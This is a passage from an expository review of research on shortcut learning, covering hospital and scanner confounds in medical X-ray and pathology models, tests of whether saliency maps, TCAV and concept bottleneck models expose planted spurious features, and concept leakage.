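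Removing the obvious markers may not help much. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped images to the area around the lungs before training a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. The network had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources, which is worse than guessing. When the COVID-19 and other pneumonia images both came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Further training on 160 images from new sources improved its accuracy on images from those sources. But heat maps of the retrained network were inconclusive, so it is unclear whether it had learned to recognize the disease or just the new sources.

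### Hip fractures in matched patients

Another way to test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut is to keep the model unchanged and choose test patients for whom the shortcut carries no information. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Features from a pretrained network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. They also predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted fracture (0.78).

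A model that did not use the image did better, predicting fractures with an AUC of 0.89 from only variables such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority. Adding the image did not improve it. Like the pneumonia rule, this result is a warning that the hospital's routines reveal a lot about the diagnosis. For example, doctors presumably mark an order as urgent when they already suspect a fracture.

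Badgeley and colleagues then built test sets in which about half the X-rays showed a fracture. In each successive set, they matched patients without fractures to patients with fractures on more variables.

| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
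| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. This test doesn't require a second hospital or retraining, but it can match only on recorded variables. Part of the drop may be harmless. Old age and low body weight make fractures more likely, so a model that picks up on them isn't necessarily relying on a spurious feature, though relying on the scanner or the order's priority is harder to justify.

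Another group's hip-fracture network did not fail this way. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on it, its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. They had fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass, but the result still suggests that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

### Whether current models still encode the hospital

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 X-rays from each of four public datasets and converted them to the same size and file format. They cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers are. A network still identified the right dataset 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was right 99.0% of the time when only the tissue around the heart and lungs remained, and 88.6% when only thin white outlines of the organs remained.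 The outlines may reflect differences in the patients' bodies, but a computer program drew them, and its output may have been affected by each dataset's image style.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also identified the same four datasets almost perfectly. They trained seven types of diagnostic network on each dataset and found substantial losses on the others. The two findings may not be connected, because the datasets also differ in their patients and in how their creators labeled the images. Two radiologists disagreed with many of the public labels in two of the datasets, so some of the loss could come from inconsistent labels.

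Pathology has the same problem, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. A pathology foundation model turns an image of tissue into a list of numbers, which other researchers use as input to diagnostic models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on images from five medical centers. A logistic regression on the numbers from one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%.

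De Jong and colleagues also classified each image by a vote among the images most similar to it. When the vote was wrong, they checked which center the misleading images came from. If the center didn't matter, about a fifth of them would have come from the same center as the image being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading images did. This connects the center to particular wrong answers, beyond showing that the model encodes it.

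*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) studied 20 models on images of lymph nodes. The center an image came from could be recovered from every model, with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across centers) between 0.91 and 1.00. The result was similar for a model trained on everyday photographs, at 0.91, so the clues to the center are in the images and don't depend on training with tissue.

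To measure which signal dominates, Grisi and colleagues calculate a margin for each image:

margin = (d_center − d_diagnosis) / (d_center + d_diagnosis)

Here d_diagnosis is the average distance to the five most similar images with the same diagnosis from other centers, and d_center is the average distance to the five most similar images with a different diagnosis from the same center. A negative margin means sharing a center makes images more alike than sharing a diagnosis does. The center could be recovered from the models Virchow2 and Hibou-L with similar balanced accuracy (0.96 and 1.00), but the margin was zero or negative for 13% of images with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L.

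In an experiment much like the one with engineered pneumonia rates, they then trained simple classifiers on each model's output while steadily strengthening the correlation between center and diagnosis. They measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on a controlled test set. Classifiers trained on the output of models with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. So models that all encode the center can differ greatly in how much a diagnosis based on their output relies on it. How accurately the center can be recovered is still a useful warning, because even small differences in that accuracy predicted the order of the models' median margins almost perfectly.

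Developers can reduce the problem. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that differences in scanners and tissue preparation biased diagnostic models built on eight foundation models. Adding a penalty for this sensitivity when training the diagnostic models made them more robust and more accurate. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, instead retrained ten foundation models. They measured robustness by counting two groups among each image's nearest neighbors: images with the same diagnosis from another center, and images with a different diagnosis from the same center. The score is the first group's share of the combined total, so 1 is the best possible. Retraining raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.87, and scores also improved for five centers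 whose images they had not used. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that scores tend to level off at around 0.9.

An average like this can hide low scores. Phikon, one of the models that Filiot and colleagues retrained, still scored only 0.24 on lymph nodes. Grisi and colleagues found that fewer than half of the lymph-node images counted toward the index, because the rest had no informative neighbors. Their own margin covers every image, but both measures need a label for the suspected factor. Neither would have detected Mount Sinai's inverted emergency images unless someone had already recorded the department or the scanner.

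## Bone-age X-rays: whether explanations reveal an unknown hospital tag

The researchers who studied the chest X-ray networks usually suspected a particular feature, such as the hospital or the scanner, and designed a test for it. A hospital that buys a network may have no such suspicion. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a spurious feature to somebody who doesn't know it exists. They planted the features themselves, so they knew what the explanations should reveal.

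One of their tasks was to classify children's hand X-rays by stage of bone development. The training data had 12,282 X-rays in five classes, from infancy to post-puberty. The researchers pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the X-rays in the pre-puberty class. In other versions of the data, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background instead. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

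### The spurious score

A network trained on tagged images might still ignore the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues measured how much each network relied on it:

spurious score = P(predicts pre-puberty with the tag | does not predict pre-puberty without the tag)

Suppose a network puts 160 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty, and someone then pastes the tag onto all of them. If 150 predictions switch to pre-puberty, the score is 0.94. If 8 switch, it is 0.05. The researchers call a network spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The experiments therefore compare very strong reliance on a planted feature with almost none, and a real network could easily fall in between.

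### Heat maps

The researchers tested four ways of making saliency maps, the kind of heat map DeGrave and colleagues used on the COVID-19 X-rays. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way.

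To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated three main measures:

- **Known signal:** the similarity between the spurious network's map of a tagged X-ray and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the similarity between the two networks' maps of an untagged X-ray. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's maps look normal.
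- **False alarm:** the similarity between the two networks' maps of a tagged X-ray. A high value is bad, because the normal network's maps look like the spurious network's.

The table's last column gives a variant of the false-alarm measure, which compares the normal network's map of a tagged X-ray with the ideal map. All values are for bone age and the hospital tag.

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Normal network's map against the ideal map |
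|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first column shows that all four methods highlight the tag when the image contains it and the network relies on it. They fail with the blurred background, where the same measure is only 0.13 to 0.21.

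Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal measure that the maps don't reveal the fault when nobody knows about the tag. Their scale treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, only guided backpropagation, at the edge of the high range, fits their conclusion. The other three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which means that the spurious network's maps look quite different from the normal network's, even without a tag in the image.

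The paper's conclusion could still be right. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points might also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.37, in which case the low values would have nothing to do with the fault. The paper gives no such baseline. A user would also normally see only one network's maps, with no normal network's maps for comparison, and might not notice anything unusual.

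The evidence on false alarms is stronger. The normal networks do not use the tag, but their maps of tagged X-rays resemble the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious networks' maps do.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. One set of networks was trained on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, a second on data where half of each had it, and a third on data where none did. The first set's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes, which shows that those networks relied on it. But heat maps from five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three sets, including the one trained without watermarks.

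The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance that the maps gave to the watermark's area. Whether the network had trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the image. They also reversed the numerical coding of brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged, and three of the five methods then generally gave the watermark less importance instead of more.

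A heat map that highlights a tag is a reason to run another test, such as swapping the markers between X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Someone who already suspects a tag can also paste it onto other images and count how many predictions change. The spurious score measures this, and it requires no explanation method. Explanations would add the most when nobody suspects a particular tag, but the evidence for them is weakest in that situation.

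### Concept tests and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that contain the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other images using the activations in one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights θ give a direction in the space of activations h, and the sensitivity of the output f for a class is

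sensitivity = ∇f(h) · θ

A positive value means that moving the activations toward the concept raises the score for that class.

A radiologist marked six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and different rows of finger joints. When the researchers also supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected the spurious network's reliance on it, but TCAV didn't detect reliance on the blur. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks, so a user would have to think of testing for a tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

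The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the network's error for a test image. If the test image had a tag, the spurious network's ranking had more tagged images near the top, but the user would have to pick a tagged test image and notice the pattern. A common check on such rankings is the share of top images in the same class as the test image. That share went up for spurious networks, so the check could make a faulty network look better than a normal one.

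### Whether people rejected the faulty model

Heat-map similarity is an indirect measure of what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, using the dog photographs instead of the X-rays. The participants were not radiologists, but about half had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

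| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model conclusively. With a warning, only TCAV did.

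Some of the explanations still had some use. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4. Participants who saw no explanation gave the spurious model a 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV seem to have become less confident in the spurious model without finding enough reason to reject it. Influential training images didn't help unwarned participants distinguish the models.

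Other studies also suggest that people need to know what to look for. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people judged how much a hate-speech classifier's predictions seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. Some types of explanation helped them, but they knew which bias to look for. *When more precision is worse* (2026) suggests that people often can't judge a model's internal representations from concept-based explanations.

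### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about a fault even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%. The score means the same thing for heat maps, influential images and concepts, so researchers can compare them directly.

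The idea comes from information theory. If spurious and normal models are equally common, a perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, is

1 − D(explanations from normal models, explanations from spurious models)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the two kinds of explanation. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers were too far from perfect for the loss to estimate D reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

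They planted three features: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three features.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
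|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate using heat maps of images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use.

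This is also a problem for the measures in the earlier paper, because visual similarity is a poor guide to how much information a map contains. For the three-dimensional shapes, the unknown-signal measure was 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high similarity, yet the classifier could tell the maps apart almost perfectly. In a separate check with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise and ideal heat maps scored almost the same on that measure (0.996 and 0.991), but their Explainer Divergence Scores were 51% and 82% respectively.

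But only the imagined user is unaware of the planted feature. The classifier learned from 140 models that somebody had already labeled as spurious or normal, and all of the spurious ones had the same fault. A hospital usually has one model and no such labels. The result shows that these simple images contain the information, but a hospital would need another way to extract it.

### Searching for faults across many images

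Several newer methods try to find suspected spurious features automatically. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. In one example, a model that had learned to rely on a planted red patch misclassified a sheep as a cow. An ordinary heat map highlighted the sheep, because the test image contained no patch. The new method highlighted the patch in the most influential training image. This partly answers the objection that the user must first find a test image with the spurious feature, although a person still has to recognize the patch as a fault.

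Other methods look for patterns across many explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that recur in explanations for a class and have a person review them. On recordings selected to contain known spurious correlations, the method reliably exposed faults such as a model's use of laughter to predict applause. A recurring sound is probably much easier to judge than a single heat map.

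A similar method for images, SpRAy, sorts heat maps into clusters that may correspond to different ways of reaching a prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual link between the spurious feature and the class. Those exceptions would expose the shortcut, but a small medical dataset may contain hardly any.

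### Whether transparent models help people more

Adebayo and colleagues did not include a transparent model, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have been better. A direct test would involve planting a fault, giving some doctors a transparent model and others an opaque model with explanations, and warning neither group. None of the studies below ran this test, but each addresses part of the question.

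The closest example with X-rays is *Attri-Net* (2024), an interpretable network that produces a picture of the typical evidence for each disease. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the network's picture for that condition. Because the picture describes the whole class, unlike a heat map of one patient, nobody has to choose a tagged X-ray first to find the tag. The developers knew the text was there, but a radiologist would probably notice printed words without being told about them. A blurred background or a scanner's brightness curve would be much harder to recognize.

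Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether transparency helps people catch a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs.

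The model added $350,000 per bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms the apartment had, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than people who didn't, so transparency made them worse at correcting the mistake. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

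In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 participants. Without help, people who saw the formula did worse again. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

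These results are good evidence against assuming that a visible formula helps people catch bad predictions. They are weaker evidence on whether an expert can find a fault by studying a model before anyone uses it. The researchers found one this way themselves when they noticed the large bathroom coefficient and invented an apartment to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. A hospital might do better to have someone inspect a model's curves in advance than to show them to a busy doctor with every prediction.

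### Data scientists reading GAMs and SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, based on the Adult census data. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP plots of an opaque boosted-tree model. The researchers had prepared six problems, mostly by altering the data.

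| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate inputs | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

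These counts are generous because the questions directed people to the relevant inputs, and the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Nearly everyone recognized the risk of distribution shift, but the researchers had asked them outright whether the model would still work on current data, so this doesn't show that the plots helped.

The false ages are the best test of how well people read a curve, because they produced a sharp spike at 38. They resemble the filled-in lung measurements in the intensive-care records, which Chen and colleagues' program could flag automatically. Seven of the 11 data scientists missed the spike or explained it away. One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

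Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same two models. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots altered to make the least important inputs look the most important. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. When the plots were altered, GAM users were also appropriately less confident that the model was reasonable.

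That didn't make them more likely to reject the model. Few people voiced suspicions, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they did so or in how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, about two thirds rated it as ready. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on a GAM curve or the equivalent SHAP plot. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about using the model.

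The survey is therefore modest evidence for GAMs. Its comparison is also confounded, because the two tools explained different models and drew different plots. The unflattering results for GAMs are fairly credible, because the researchers included Nori and Caruana, who helped develop the GAM software.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) later watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore data about *Titanic* passengers. The novices let the SHAP plots guide them, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and used the plots selectively. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the data and model correctly and the experts 74%, apparently because the novices studied the plots more thoroughly. The study had no GAM group, so it did not retest the advantage Kaur and colleagues found.

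## Bird photographs: image models that predict through named concepts

A GAM fitted to bird photographs would have no curves worth reading, because each one would describe a single pixel, as with the chest X-rays. Data scientists can misread even a curve for a familiar feature such as age.

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages, and only the second is readable. First, a neural network as opaque as any other image network predicts a list of named attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. A simple model then predicts the species from those attributes alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The second stage is a logistic regression, so a birdwatcher can look up the 112 weights for crows and check that black wings make the model more likely to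 predict a crow.

Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent:** the network learns to predict attributes from photographs, and the second stage separately learns to predict species from the true attributes.
- **Sequential:** the network learns first, and the second stage then learns from the network's predicted attributes.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together by minimizing (species error) + λ × (attribute error). With a small λ, the network can distort the attributes if that helps to identify the species.

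### Swapping the backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested the models under a shift by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training images, each species always appeared in the same kind of place, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. In the test images, the researchers reassigned the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. The table gives the share of birds each model misidentified, along with results from separate models trained and tested on the original photographs.

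| Model | Original photographs | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Concept model, joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Concept model, sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Concept model, independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concept models were less accurate on the original photographs but clearly more accurate when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appears against many kinds of background during training, which weakens its link to any one of them.

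Concept models can still rely on the background, though. All birds of a species were given the same attributes, so the place shown in a training photo determined all 112 attributes as well as the species. A network could therefore predict a cuckoo's attributes from the forest path alone. This may be why the concept models still got nearly half of the birds wrong.

The experiment measures robustness to a shift, not the ability to detect one. The researchers created the shift themselves and calculated the error rates from labeled test photographs. They warn that an arbitrary set of attributes wouldn't necessarily make a model more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) supports this warning. In its tests on bird photographs altered in various ways, concept models were not consistently more robust than standard ones, but were sensitive in different places.

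### What a user could detect from the attributes

All 112 attributes describe birds, so no weight in the second stage refers to a background. A birdwatcher could read every weight and find them all sensible without learning that the model depended on forest paths in the background.

Checking the predicted attributes against individual photographs would be more useful. With swapped backgrounds, the concept models got about 8 of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph, compared with about 4 in the original experiment. Someone who saw "red wings" next to a picture of a black bird would know that the first stage had failed. To trace the failure to the background, they would have to notice that the same mistakes recurred in photographs with similar backgrounds.

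A network can predict an attribute correctly without using the part of the bird that the attribute describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues covered parts of the birds with black patches. Covering the part that an attribute describes changed the network's output for that attribute by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the network still predicted the tail color with the tail hidden, presumably from the head and body. Predicting the color this way can fail when a bird has an unusual combination of colors.

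Attributes can also help detect a shift without labels for the target images. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) tested each predicted attribute for a difference in distribution between source and target images, then ranked the attributes by their share of the total test statistic. On computer-generated shapes, the method detected a change in size and correctly ranked size first. Tests on the output of an ordinary shape classifier mostly missed the change, because a network that only has to name the shape can discard information about size.

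However, the method can identify a shift only in terms of the concepts on its list. With the 112 bird attributes, it would detect a change of setting from forests to coffee shops only if the change affected the predicted attributes, and it would then wrongly attribute the shift to features such as wings or beaks.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a predicted attribute carries information that its name doesn't cover. The second stage usually receives a probability or log-odds value for each attribute instead of a yes or no, and small differences in that value can encode the extra information.

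In an invented example, species A and species B both have black wings. In the training photographs, A always appears over water and B in a forest. The network is slightly more confident that the wings are black when the bird is over water, so the second stage learns to choose A whenever the log-odds for black wings are above 3.4.

| Photograph | Probability of black wings | Log-odds | Prediction |
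|---|---|---|---|
| Source: A over water | 0.99 | 4.6 | A |
| Source: B in a forest | 0.90 | 2.2 | B |
| Target: A in a forest | 0.90 | 2.2 | B (wrong) |
| Target: B over water | 0.99 | 4.6 | A (wrong) |

A user would correctly see "black wings" in all four cases. The model identifies every bird in the source correctly and misidentifies every bird in the target, but nothing on the attribute list explains the difference.

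Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The true attributes were "no" for every image, so they were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second stage that used the predicted probabilities still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted probability of "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, so it contains information about the digit's shape. The network learned the attributes before the second stage was trained, so leakage doesn't require joint training.

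Leakage probably isn't the main cause of the errors on images with swapped backgrounds. The independent model's second stage was trained on true yes-or-no attributes, so it couldn't have learned to infer the background from small differences in the predicted probabilities. The independent model still made as many errors as the joint model, which suggests that the swapped backgrounds caused errors mostly by making the models predict the wrong attributes.

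### Tests for leakage

The digit experiment tests whether the second stage beats guessing when it is given only attributes that should be useless. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ran this test on two artificial datasets. Accuracy was high when the second stage received probabilities and fell to about 50% when the model rounded them to yes or no. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the test to attributes that are somewhat useful. It trains one classifier on the true attributes and another on the predicted ones, starting with the attributes least correlated with the class, and measures how much better the second classifier does.

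A purity test checks whether a model's output for one attribute can predict another attribute. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent attributes, where the class was "yes" if at least two of them were present. A model trained on only two of the attributes should reach an AUC of 0.875, but theirs reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs predicted the missing attribute with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true attributes were unrelated.

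One can also replace all the predicted attributes with the true ones. This should help the model, so if accuracy falls, the second stage was relying on something else. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models of computer-generated shapes that both predicted the attributes essentially perfectly. With true attributes, one did as well as a second stage trained on them, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Ordinary accuracy figures gave no hint of this difference. A model can pass the replacement test and still leak, though, so Parisini and colleagues also define a score for each attribute:

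leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true attribute, ĉ is the predicted one and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces that uncertainty. In the black-wings example, the true attribute does not reduce the uncertainty and the predicted value removes it entirely, so the score is 1, the maximum. Across models trained on the bird photographs, the average score had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy lost in the replacement test.

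A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four kinds of concept model: 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more flexible designs, and only 0.002 for a fourth design. The fourth model has hardly any leakage because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which also means that its concepts don't explain its predictions.

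These tests require the true attributes for comparison, and they show that something has leaked but not what. To find out whether the background has leaked, someone would have to paste the same bird onto different backgrounds and see whether the prediction changes, much as researchers swapped the markers between chest X-rays.

### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every attribute to yes or no. In the black-wings example, the second stage could then no longer tell A from B, which would make it obvious that the list lacks a useful attribute. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no attributes can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image, so rounding doesn't guarantee an end to leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that increasing λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

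Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real attribute lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper also shows that a model can leak and still respond properly when a user corrects its attributes. This is a reasonable argument about accuracy, but it is much less reassuring for someone looking for bias, because the information missing from the attribute list could as easily be the background as a real feature of the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

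Leakage can also interfere with corrections after a shift. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every attribute. Models that represent each attribute with a long list of numbers remained less accurate than on clean photographs, because the corrections left the distorted extra information in place. Their own model, MixCEM, multiplies the extra information by 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty of the attribute prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5 it drops all the extra information, and at 0.99 it keeps 92%. This suits noisy images, which make the network's predictions less certain. It might not help with swapped backgrounds, since predictions can be confident when the bird and the place are each familiar, even if the two never appeared together in training.

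Another approach is to include backgrounds among the concepts, where people can see them. Some concept models find their own concepts in the data or score images against a list of words, so their concepts can include "beach" or "grass". In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), an expert marks the concepts that shouldn't matter. A program then gives more weight to photographs that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and retrains the model. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images improved by up to 26%.

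Much as with the asthma term, the model needs retraining after a concept is deleted, because other concepts may carry part of the deleted one's information and the model may have given the useful concepts too little weight. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), deleting the background concepts without retraining raised accuracy on land birds over water by 40 percentage points but lowered it on waterbirds over water by 53 points. Retraining with only bird concepts improved the worst group's accuracy by 6 to 13 points.

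### Tracking yellow cars and convertibles

All of these models need a bottleneck from the start. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, instead put names on the parts of a finished model. CLIP is a widely used model trained to match images with their captions, and it represents both as points in the same space. In the version they studied, the final layer's neurons feed into several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. The image's representation is exactly the sum of the contributions from every pair of neuron and head:

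image representation = Σ over neurons n and heads h of r(n, h)

Each contribution lies in the same space as the captions, so one can compare it with words. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with a particular head responds most to butterflies on clothing.

Bu and Gandelsman applied this to Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs from different model years. For "yellow", they took the five pairs most similar to the word and measured their contribution as a share of the whole representation. The yearly averages roughly followed the true proportion of yellow cars. The reported correlations, averaged over the years, were 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These are point-biserial correlations, which compare a yes-or-no label with a continuous score, so they probably measure how well the score separates yellow cars from others within a year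 more than how closely it follows the trend across years.

This method can monitor covariate shift with little computation, because a single pass through the model gives scores for tens of thousands of pairs, and it needs no labels for the target images. But the researchers chose the two words in advance and did not test whether the method would flag an unexpected change. It also covers only the last layer, and many pairs still respond to several unrelated things. Even a perfect score for "yellow" would show only that yellow cars had become more common. It would take a separate test to find out whether a classifier's predictions depended on the color.

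### Spurious cues in language models

Researchers have used labeled internal features more directly to find spurious cues in text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. People can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. In a set of short biographies, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found features for medical and academic terms, but also features that detected "he" or female names.

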